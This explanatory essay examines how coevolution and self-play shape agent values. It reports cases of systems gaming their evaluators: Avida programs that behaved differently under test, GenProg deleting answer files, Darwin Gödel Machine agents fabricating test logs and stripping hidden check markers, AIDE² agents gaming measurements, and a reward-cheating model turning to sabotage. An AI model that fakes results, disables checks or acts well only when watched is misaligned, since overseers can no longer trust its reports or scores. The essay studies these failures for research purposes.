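# What values emerge when AI capabilities come from multi-agent coevolution rather than imitation

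## How coevolution trains agents and what counts as a value

In artificial intelligence, coevolution means selecting or training agents by how well they do against other agents that are also changing. Biologists coined the word to describe how species influence each other's evolution, and their early examples were plants and the insects that feed on them. Engineers have used the idea to evolve simulated predators and prey, to train programs that play Go and chess, and more recently to improve agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

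Language models first learn by imitation, which gives them most of their abilities. They learn to reproduce what humans did or wrote, and they pick up human manners along with grammar and arithmetic. An agent whose abilities come from contests with other agents might also have human habits such as honesty or restraint if those habits help it win, or if its training started from human behaviour and the contests never changed that behaviour much. Otherwise there is no obvious reason to expect these habits, and researchers have to observe what the agent pursues.

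### What imitation supplies

The objective of imitation fits on one line. Take a situation x from the human record, and let y be the word a person wrote next or the move a person played. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to y. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that fix its behaviour, to make this quantity as small as possible:

−E[log π(y | x)], with y drawn from what humans did

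E is the average over the record. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the human's next word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model trains on books, code and web pages, applies this objective at enormous scale.

The prediction objective contains no term for honesty, but training on it still produces human-like behaviour, because predicting people requires some model of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The paper cites slips that nobody would have trained on purpose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. It leaves open how much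 of a model's behaviour the assistant character accounts for.

Imitation teaches a model human vices as well as virtues, because people lie, bluff and bear grudges in the training text. A language model that misleads a rival in a negotiation may have learned to do so from that text, before it ever competed against other agents.

A network that starts from random weights begins with no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues mention the programs that reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go without training on human games, and conclude that any goal-directed behaviour in these programs cannot be based on human characters.

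### The coevolution loop

Agents can gain abilities by competing, without a teacher, because opponents give each other new problems to solve. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and once the player has found it there is nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied people for millennia. Each time one player changes strategy, the other's best reply changes too. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum because the players generate it themselves.

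The loop that produces such a series runs as follows.

1. Start with a population of agents whose behaviour differs. This can mean hundreds of small programs, or one neural network together with stored copies of its earlier selves.
2. Add variation. An evolutionary system alters some agents at random; a learning system lets an agent try actions it does not usually take.
3. Stage contests, which may be games, hunts, negotiations or bids for a contract.
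4. Turn the results into fitness: the score, or simply the rate of copying, that decides which agents persist into the next round. Whatever assigns fitness is the evaluator. It can be a test, a rule, a judge model, a customer or an opponent.
5. Copy the fitter agents, or adjust weights so that the behaviour that did well becomes more likely.
6. Go back to the contests with the changed population.

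The last step makes the process coevolution, because each agent is now part of the environment that determines the others' fitness. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a fixed function gives an agent the same score regardless of the other agents. Coevolution uses relative fitness, which in the simplest case is an agent's average result against the opponents it meets. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023) compares relative fitness to a foot race, which is won by whoever finishes first. Each step of its simulation draws three prey and three predators at random. The predators compete to target prey most accurately, and the prey compete to stay hidden from those three predators.

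Because fitness is relative, whether a human habit such as keeping promises helps an agent depends on the opponents it meets. Suppose an agent that breaks promises earns 90 points against opponents that forget and 40 against opponents that remember, while an agent that keeps promises earns 60 against either. If four fifths of the population forget, the promise-breaker averages 80 and the promise-keeper 60. If only one fifth forget, the promise-breaker averages 50 and falls behind the promise-keeper, though neither agent has changed. *Evidence of coevolution in multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2009) describes the general effect, in which changing who meets whom can reorder the fitness ranking. Whether coevolution favours honesty therefore depends on the whole population and can change during a single run.

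A rising score does not guarantee a better agent. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) treats fitness in these systems as an estimate from a sample of a population that is itself evolving. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) distinguishes subjective fitness, the result against current opponents, from objective fitness, the quality the designer wanted. It attributes the typical failures of coevolution to uncertainty over whether progress in one means progress in the other. Ideally, coevolution produces an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve. The population may instead cycle back to old strategies, because each strategy beats the one before it but none beats all the others.

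### Three kinds of training

Three rather different procedures go through this loop, and writers often run them together.

The oldest method is evolution by copying and mutation. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. A computer meets them by copying a data structure, changing the copies at random and letting some leave more descendants than others. The structure may encode a program, a robot's controller or the weights of a neural network. Weights change between parent and offspring, and the population adapts through selection, so no agent needs to learn anything in its own lifetime.

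In engineering, the researcher usually writes the fitness function, such as the distance a legged robot walks before it falls. In the other common set-up, digital organisms compete for processor time or storage space, and nobody specifies a goal. A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new behaviour with no fixed final goal. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes this definition exact by requiring the output to stay both novel and learnable to an observer. Output is novel if something harder to predict always lies ahead, and learnable if seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions.

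Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself, nowadays mostly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions led to reward. It changes weights directly, in many small steps. Its objective looks much like the one for imitation:

−E[A(x, y) · log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the agent's own behaviour

The agent, rather than a human, supplies the actions, and A, the advantage, measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's other attempts in the same situation. In a contest, A also depends on how the opponent plays. Self-play need not involve selection among many agents. It can train a single network against stored copies of itself, which do not reproduce. Leibo and colleagues explain that designers keep these copies because old strategies can return if the agent forgets how to beat them. Some methods combine learning with selection, including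 one by Leibo and colleagues in which subpopulations of learners grow in proportion to their success.

Language-model agents that rewrite their own instructions after a contest are the newest of the three. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent language-model systems, describes how the model's weights stay frozen while the system edits the prompt, the text that sets out the agent's role and rules of thumb. NegotiationGym refines its negotiators' prompts using utility functions computed from past interactions. Other systems edit a memory, such as AgentCourt, which stages adversarial trials in a simulated courtroom and lets its agents accumulate statutes, practical experience and precedents. Selection among many agents occurs only if a further process compares whole designs and keeps the better ones.

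Whether coevolution changes a model's weights matters a great deal for its human habits. If the weights stay frozen, the model keeps everything it learned from people, however many contests it plays. A new instruction can bring out a more ruthless character, and deleting the instruction removes it. Self-play that updates the weights can erode the habits themselves, and editing the instructions can't restore them.

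### Three starting points

Where training begins matters at least as much as how it proceeds.

Some systems use no human data. The standard example is AlphaZero, which plays chess, shogi and Go. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) credit its strength to opponents that improved exactly as fast as it did. People still chose the game, its rules and what counted as winning. Human-looking behaviour can also appear without any human source. Leibo and colleagues report that a sister program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences used by Go experts, and later discarded some of them for its own variants. Resemblance to people is therefore weak evidence that an agent inherited anything from them, because the task may reward the same move.

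Other systems train on human data before they compete. In methods such as Absolute Zero, a language model already pretrained on human text plays two roles, one that poses problems and one that solves them. Gao and colleagues describe such methods as starting from "zero or minimal external data", which can mislead because it is true of the problems but not of the model.

There is some reason to expect much of the human start to survive, though how much is an empirical question. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating supplied answers, then tested it on unrelated older skills. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while imitation eroded them. The likely mechanism, visible in the formula for self-play,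 is that the agent learns only from its own output, so training shifts probability among things it was already inclined to do. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and the retrained model, which measures how much their probability distributions over actions differ. A curve fitted to KL divergence alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy task with handwritten digits, and 71 percent in the language models.

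This is only partly encouraging for the survival of human habits. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly measured skills such as coding and general knowledge rather than conduct, and their reward was a fixed check of correctness. In a contest, opponents keep changing, so the agent may keep changing for as long as the contest lasts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on the rewards of its coding tasks went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding, including sabotage. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to make models less like their human-derived base, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

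The remaining option is to train agents through competition while anchoring them to human data throughout. The anchor is a term or procedure that penalises departure from behaviour learned from humans, often using KL divergence. R-Few, a self-play method covered by Gao and colleagues, takes a looser approach, tying the agent that invents problems to a small set of human examples so that its output does not drift or lose variety. An anchor keeps an agent close to human behaviour, including the flaws in that behaviour.

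### What counts as a value

We can't infer an agent's values from its fitness function. Evolution favoured whatever spread genes, yet people want sugar, and few care about spreading their genes as such. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position* to argue that values in open-ended systems emerge from the dynamics of the process, without anyone specifying them as objectives, and can change over time.

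Here, a value is what an agent reliably pursues or avoids across situations, as inferred from its behaviour. The agent need not feel or intend anything, so the definition can apply even to a ten-line program shaped by selection, which has no foresight. A single action does not establish a value, since an agent that shares food once may be generous, repaying a debt, or malfunctioning. To count as evidence of a value, a behaviour must persist when something else changes, and three changes are especially informative.

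Changing an agent's opponents can help show whether a behavior is a value or a tactic. The agent in the earlier example might keep its promises only because its rivals remember broken ones. If it starts to cheat as soon as it faces opponents that forget, promise-keeping was a tactic, and the score is a better candidate for what it values. If it keeps its promises even when that lowers its score, the evidence that it values promise-keeping is much stronger.

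One test of whether a model holds a value is whether its preference persists when the task, or even just its wording, changes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading language models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, varying only the order of the answer options and whether the model replied with a number or in words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries. They also found that a well-known result about models' preferences failed to replicate when models could answer that they were indifferent.

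Choices that a model has to act on are better evidence than answers to a questionnaire. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. Consistent patterns appeared across all 20, including a strong aversion to questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The measured effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues think that many of the preferences they found have no evident source in the training objectives. However, the models could not declare indifference, so Khan and colleagues' objection partly applies here too.

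Finally, researchers can change the observer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that can tell it is being evaluated may behave better than it otherwise would, to satisfy the examiner, or worse, because nothing in a simulation has consequences. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows that test conditions can hide a change even when the model doesn't recognize the test. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, a growing share of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest and human oversight barely changed until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as that share grew. Kaplan notes that asking the model about itself would not have helped, because the altered weights also produce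 its self-description.

In a coevolving system, the evaluator decides which agents persist based on the behavior it observes. An agent that behaves well only in front of the evaluator therefore earns the same fitness as one that behaves well everywhere.

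## Programs that adapted to their tests: Avida and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, once bred a population of programs that behaved as he wanted only while he was testing them. Lehman and colleagues include the story in their collection of first-hand accounts of digital evolution. Ofria was using Avida, a research platform where short self-copying programs, called digital organisms, evolve. A run typically starts from an ancestor of about fifty instructions that can only reproduce. Copying errors introduce mutations. Organisms that evolve the ability to perform certain logical tasks on the numbers they receive are allowed to run faster, so they copy themselves sooner.

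Ofria was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. Fast replication helps a lineage under those conditions, and so does robustness, meaning code that a random change is less likely to break. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop replication speed from improving. After each mutation, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

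Replication rates held steady for a while, then began to climb. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared, so they looked slow in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test, and the mutants that passed went on to replicate faster than their ancestors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

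Ofria revised his test each time the programs adapted to it, which led to a short arms race between him and the programs. This is not coevolution in the strict sense, because the test did not evolve by itself.

### Why selection is enough

A program can "recognise" the test inputs without knowing about the test, because it needs only a branch in its code whose outcome depends on a number it reads. Copying errors produce many such branches, most of them useless or harmful. Ofria's system deleted mutants that replicated faster on the test inputs and spared those that were faster only on other inputs. The spared mutants then filled the population.

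The geneticist George Price gave a general formula for this kind of change in 1970. Let z be any trait, w the number of copies an organism leaves, and w̄ the average of w. Leaving aside changes that arise in the copying itself,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The covariance, Cov, is positive when organisms with more of the trait leave more copies. In Ofria's set-up, it was negative for speed in the test, because fast mutants died there, and positive for speed in the normal environment. The two speeds are linked in an ordinary organism. Once a mutation lets them vary separately, selection lowers the first and raises the second, a result the formula gives without any term for what an organism knows or wants.

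A mutant lineage can also benefit from risking removal by the test. Suppose a hundred mutants perform a task half the time and the test removes fifty of them. If each survivor leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than its rivals, the survivors make up the loss within eight generations, as long as few of their offspring mutate again and have to be retested.

The halting misled Ofria to the organisms' advantage, so it was deceptive in effect even though the organisms could not have intended it. The same is true of robots that evolved to hide food from their rivals.

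### Tierra, where nobody set a test

Unlike Avida, which rewarded tasks its designers had chosen, Tierra had no designed fitness function. In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990, self-replicating machine-code programs ran together in a virtual computer. The system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, and copying errors introduced mutations. A program's fitness was the rate at which it got itself copied. Ray expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

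The most famous programs in Tierra were parasites. A Tierra program moves around its own code using templates, short patterns that mark where a jump should land, but a jump could also land on a matching template in a neighbour. Some programs lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter, so they took less processor time to copy. Programs whose templates no longer matched were immune until parasites evolved ways around the immunity. Hyper-parasites then captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves. Other programs benefited from sharing code with identical neighbours, and cheats evolved to exploit them.

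Exploitation persisted without a designed score because programs could exploit their neighbours instead. Both exploitation and cooperation arose from selection for copying, with no human behaviour to imitate.

Some evolved behaviour persists after it stops being advantageous. In Aevol, another digital evolution system, researchers let organisms secrete a molecule that helped everyone nearby but reduced the maker's own fitness. They kept this reduction small until secretion evolved, then increased it. Most populations soon lost the secretion genes, but a few kept them, even when the researchers reran the second stage many times. In those populations, the secretion genes often overlapped with genes the organism needed to live, so a mutation could rarely remove the secretion genes without damaging the essential ones. This cooperation is closer to a value than the halting in Avida is, because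 it survived a change in incentives. Habits learned from people might survive competition in the same way if they are closely tied to abilities that the competition rewards.

Selection can even favour resistance to change. Evolved programs tend to fill up with junk code, which makes a random change less likely to hit anything important. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, selection drove it to zero, which helped in the short run but prevented adaptation later.

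### Scores that measured the wrong thing

Evolution often satisfies a fitness function without producing the behaviour its designer wanted. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored each one by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which improved their measured jump height nearly tenfold by toppling over and swinging their feet into the air.

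Evolved programs can also exploit software tests. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, keeps the candidates that pass the most tests. When researchers gave it a sorting program to fix, it made the program always return an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and it and all the other candidates then received full marks.

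These failures call for different remedies. Krcah's towers were the same whether or not anyone was scoring them, so he could see the fault by looking and write a better score. Ofria's organisms behaved differently outside the test, so watching the test more closely would not have revealed the fault. The candidate that deleted the answers damaged the evaluator itself, so the remedy is to keep the evaluator out of reach of whatever it scores. If the evaluator is a judge that can be persuaded, agents can also learn to win by sales talk and fabrication, as *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports of language models.

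In each case, selection favored the easier way to get a high score. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task, and compare the results to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, so their collection shows what can happen but can't be used to estimate a rate. Better evidence that the problem is routine comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes changes to code and an evolutionary process keeps the best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes gaming the score as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. It remained common even though a second agent checked each set-up for known loopholes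 before the run began.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to change programs, which allows far more elaborate changes than copying errors can produce. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test.

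Each agent is a language model with frozen weights plus a harness, the code that holds its prompts, tools and working routine. Only the harness evolves. The process starts from one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the system picks a parent, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Weak agents keep some chance of becoming parents, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

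After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Much of this improvement was genuine skill. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot without having trained on it, about twice the starting agent's score. When run with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the original harness. The changes were the sort a human engineer might make, such as more precise file-editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best.

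This is a borderline case of coevolution. These agents compete only for the chance to reproduce, never playing against each other, and the benchmark stays fixed. But each rewrite comes from an agent that earlier rounds of selection produced.

Some of the agents reported work they had not done. In its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped build the system, describes a model that wrote a log showing passing results for software tests it had never run. The log became part of the model's input, and the model then treated its code as tested. Zhang and colleagues noticed that this tended to happen when the input had grown very long. The fault came from the underlying model rather than from selection.

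The team then tried to use evolution to stop agents from inventing tool use. They scored agents on whether their logs were free of it, using a hidden check that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent reached 1.67 out of a possible 2 by legitimate means. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. The check found nothing wrong, but the underlying problem remained. The team caught this because the archive records every change. They also found such exploits were more frequent when agents could read the checking code.

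It is unclear whether that agent was trying to cheat. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a move to a more structured log format. The agent may have ignored an instruction while tidying up, or it may have been trying to disable a check that it guessed was there. The score would have been perfect in either case.

### The successors of 2026

Later systems changed how parents are chosen or let agents rewrite more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, listed in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a combined measure of an agent and its descendants. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents edit the procedure that proposes improvements. In their main experiments, they kept the evaluation and the method of choosing parents fixed, partly for safety. They also withheld the final test tasks from the agents.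 This prevents direct leakage of the test, but they acknowledge that agents could still game the training tasks.

An outside audit suggests that the problem persists. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model read the released records of several such systems and flag edits that broke a condition the agent should have kept, such as recording results accurately or staying within its permissions. It flagged at least one edit in 63.1 percent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6 percent of Hyperagents' rounds. Some flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents, which had an average of 3.5 flagged edits for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 for Hyperagents.

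The audit gives good reason to read these systems' edits closely, but its figures are a poor estimate of how many are bad. They aren't rates of cheating, because the labels don't account for intent or for whether an edit raised the score. In trials with planted edits, the auditor caught about three quarters of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. If that error rate held for every edit, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits may trigger fewer, since the harmless edits in the trials were built to resemble the bad ones, and a system called AFlow had flagged edits in only 18.3 percent of its rounds. Still, an edit flagged in error can survive selection as easily as a harmful one.

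Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found the opposite trend. Their system, AIDE², rewrites agents that carry out AI research tasks. The agents see one set of scores as they work, but the system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on data that the agents never see. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then gave the agents an unrelated job, writing faster code for graphics chips, and checked whether the measured gains held up when the code was used in real training programs. The starting agent gamed the measurement in 21 of 38 cases (55 percent), and the final agent did so in 12 (32 percent). An agent that human engineers had developed over two years gamed it in 39 percent.

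More than half the cases involved gaming before any selection had taken place, so the tendency came from the language model and its original harness. Selection on hidden scores then seems to have reduced gaming, though 38 cases is a small sample and the researchers could not say which rewrites were responsible. One possible cause is a reminder, added to every code-writing prompt, that the score would be based on private data.

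The final AIDE² agent also included a patch for a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw rather than exploiting it. But a crash that wipes out every result also hurts the agent's grade, so an honest agent and a self-interested one would both have reason to patch it. An auditor who objects to any tampering with the evaluator might have flagged the patch.

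### What gaming a test shows about values

The halting in Avida depended on the fixed inputs of Ofria's test, and it no longer helped organisms pass once he varied the inputs. Faster replication outside the test is a better candidate for something the organisms pursued, because it returned after each of his first two designs. But this shows what selection favoured in a lineage over many generations. It does not establish that any single organism would have tried other ways to replicate faster if its usual way had been blocked.

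The agent that removed the markers provides even less evidence. It made one edit in one run, and the edit has a possible innocent explanation. To show that the agent valued a high score over honest work, researchers would have to test it with other checks and tasks, including some where disabling the check would not benefit it. The AIDE² experiment comes closer to this because it measured gaming on a kind of task that was not used in selection. The model's weights stayed the same, so the change was in how the harness directed the model.

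Gaming a test can reveal more, or do more damage, when training changes the model's weights to produce it. This happened in the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied, where cheating came with a wider change in behavior. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, someone could undo the edit to the agent's code and have the same model as before, including its tendency to invent test results.

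## Predators, prey and sorting networks: arms races that progress, stall or cycle

Ofria redesigned his test by hand each time his organisms adapted to it. The alternative is to let the test evolve too, which Hillis (1990) tried on sorting networks in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*.

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps that puts numbers in order. Each step is a comparator, which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Using fewer comparators means less work, and people had spent years reducing the number needed to sort 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a method that needed 65 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reached 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Green reached 60 later that year, which was still the record when Hillis began.

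Hillis bred populations of 65,536 networks, at first scoring each one by how many lists in a random sample it sorted correctly. The best network he found this way had 65 comparators. The runs stalled early because the population filled with one or a few good designs that were hard to improve without first making them worse. By then nearly every network passed nearly every test, so the tests hardly distinguished between them.

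He then added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network in the same place failed to sort. When an imperfect network became common, the lists it failed on became common too, and other designs spread. These runs were still changing after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 comparators, four fewer than without parasites and one more than Green's.

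The runs with parasites could also last longer, because each network needed fewer tests per generation. Extra time probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the runs without parasites tended to stall within a few hundred generations. But Hillis started every network with the same 32 comparators that begin most of the short networks people had designed.

Evolving tests can expose only the failures that the scoring rule can detect. Hillis's rule checked whether a network's output was in order. This was sound because a comparator can only swap numbers, so an ordered output must be the input correctly sorted. GenProg's program returned an empty list, which always counts as sorted, so no evolved test would have exposed the failure.

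### Predators and prey that repeated themselves

Unlike sorting networks, which can be judged by whether they sort a list correctly, predators and prey have no fixed standard of success. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) asked whether arms races arise at all under these conditions.

Nolfi and Floreano used Kheperas, small wheeled robots, in a square arena 47 centimetres across. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey had only infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres, but it could drive twice as fast. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within about 50 seconds; otherwise the prey scored 1. A small neural network steered each robot, and its weights evolved from random values, so the robots did not imitate human behaviour. Each population had 100 members, which faced the best opponents of the ten preceding generations,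 and the top 20 left five mutated offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each, in a simulator tested on the real robots.

In every run, the predators alternated between chasing the prey and lying in wait, while the prey alternated between sitting still near a wall and racing around the arena. Chasing catches prey that sit still, but racing prey escape because they are faster than the predators. Lying in wait catches racing prey, which sooner or later come within reach, but it fails when the prey sit still, because neither robot approaches the other. Chasing then works again.

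In the best run, the prey took up racing at generation 21, dropped it at generation 36, and took it up again at generations 58 and 98. The predators began lying in wait at generation 10, stopped at generation 38, and returned to it at generation 57. An observer who saw only generation 30 might have concluded that the prey valued staying on the move, but by generation 40 they had stopped, even though the arena and the scoring were the same.

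Prey usually started the changes, because their senses limited how far they could improve a strategy. Some evolved a mixed strategy, circling quietly until they detected a predator and then racing away. This could in principle beat both kinds of predator, but the prey had no sensors facing left-rear or right-rear, so they often noticed the predator too late.

### Why old strategies return

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game that produces such a cycle. Suppose a large population contains players of all three kinds, and let x be the share that plays one of them, such as rock. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, gives the change in that share:

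rate of change of x = x · (f − f̄)

Here f is the average payoff to that strategy against the current population, and f̄ is the average payoff over all strategies. A strategy spreads if it does better than average.

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a population starts with 50 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average score is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The population average is zero because every win is someone else's loss. Paper scores above that average, so its share grows while the other two shrink. Once paper is more common than rock, scissors scores above zero and starts to grow, and its growth later lifts rock's score above zero.

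The equation also shows that the population never settles. The three payoffs always add up to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant, here at 0.03. Equal shares would give a product of about 0.037, so this population can never reach the even mixture. Each share keeps swinging between roughly 18 and 52 percent.

The swings grow when the population changes in separate generations. If each strategy's share is multiplied by one plus its payoff, the next generation is 45 percent rock, 39 percent paper and 16 percent scissors. One generation later, paper has reached 50 percent and scissors is about to start growing again. The product of the three shares falls at every step, so the population moves further from an even mixture. In a small population, one strategy may die out until a mutation brings it back.

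The same equation makes playing paper spread in the first few generations and later decline. If playing paper were a habit people value, such as sharing or telling the truth, its early spread would look like good news.

### Other ways to stall

Coevolution can also stop making progress without any cycle. Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, describe a simple model of this that Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack built in 2001. Two populations of 25 individuals compete. Each individual is a number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Both populations climb to the maximum when each individual meets 15 opponents, but they periodically disengage when each meets only one. During disengagement, one side wins so regularly that selection has no differences in results to act on. If every member of a population loses, the best losers leave no more offspring than the worst, so the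 covariance in Price's formula between the trait and the number of copies is zero.

Nolfi and Floreano saw the same problem when they stopped the prey from evolving. In a harder arena with obstacles and light sensors, they took the best prey from each of ten coevolutionary runs and tried to evolve new predators against it from scratch. In eight of the ten cases, the predators never learned to catch it even 15 percent of the time, because nearly all the early ones scored zero. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught the best prey at least 25 percent of the time in nine of the ten runs. They had started against easy prey, so some of them scored from the beginning.

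One remedy for disengagement is to weaken the stronger side's incentive to win every contest. John Cartlidge returned to Hillis's sorting networks and changed the parasites' scoring so that beating some networks gave a higher score than beating all of them. Selection among the networks depends on such differences in their results. Noble reports that the new scoring reduced disengagement.

Over-specialisation appears when Watson and Pollack give each individual ten numbers instead of one and decide each contest by the number on which the two players differ most. A large lead in one number is then enough to win, so the populations concentrate on a few numbers at a time and neglect the rest, and no true generalist evolves.

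Selection can even make individuals worse if players instead compare only the number on which they are closest, and the higher one wins. Take three players with two numbers each: A has 3 and 8, B has 6 and 7, and C has 4 and 6. A and B are closest on the second number, so A wins by 8 to 7. B and C are also closest on the second, and B wins by 7 to 6. C and A are closest on the first, and C wins by 4 to 3. A population that moves from B to A to C wins at each step, but the total of each player's two numbers falls from 13 to 11 to 10.

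Learning can also stop while scores stay high. If a teacher program earns credit when a student answers its questions correctly, and the student earns credit for the same answers, both can score well on easy questions and neither gains by moving to harder ones. Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, warn that a teacher and a student can collude in this way and make learning fail. The same year, Sevan Ficici and Pollack called such outcomes mediocre stable states. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) still counts them, along with the collapse of one side, as a key difficulty in keeping an arms race going.

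In a mediocre stable state, the student exploits the evaluator, but neither has to deceive the other. The student gets full marks without the ability the marks were supposed to measure, and the evaluator has no reason to object. This is also hard to spot from the scores, whereas a disengaged population shows a long run of zeros.

### Measuring progress

Scores against current opponents are a poor measure of progress. If predators and prey improve at the same rate, the predators' success rate stays flat, just as it would if nobody improved. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

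In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed getting round this by testing the current best individual against its opponents' ancestors. An arms race should produce predators that can catch the prey of every earlier generation. If the latest predators can't catch prey from 40 generations back, the population has lost an earlier ability. Nolfi and Floreano extended the test to the best opponents from every generation, including later ones. In their basic set-up, the average score on this test over ten runs did not rise in 100 generations.

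In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) distinguishes local progress against current opponents from historical progress against earlier ones and global progress against opponents in general. A lineage can make local progress without historical progress, as the robots did, or historical progress without global progress.

### Keeping old opponents

The obvious way to stop a population from losing its ability to beat old opponents is to keep testing it against them. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a hall of fame, which stores the best individual from every generation and uses these individuals to test new ones. A strategy that beats only the latest opponents then scores badly.

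Nolfi and Floreano chose each robot's ten opponents at random from a "hall of fame" of all earlier generations. Strategies lasted longer, so evolution could refine them, and the best robots earned nearly perfect scores against opponents from every generation of their run. Robots bred this way also did somewhat better against robots bred without a hall of fame, though their advantage was smaller than expected from those scores.

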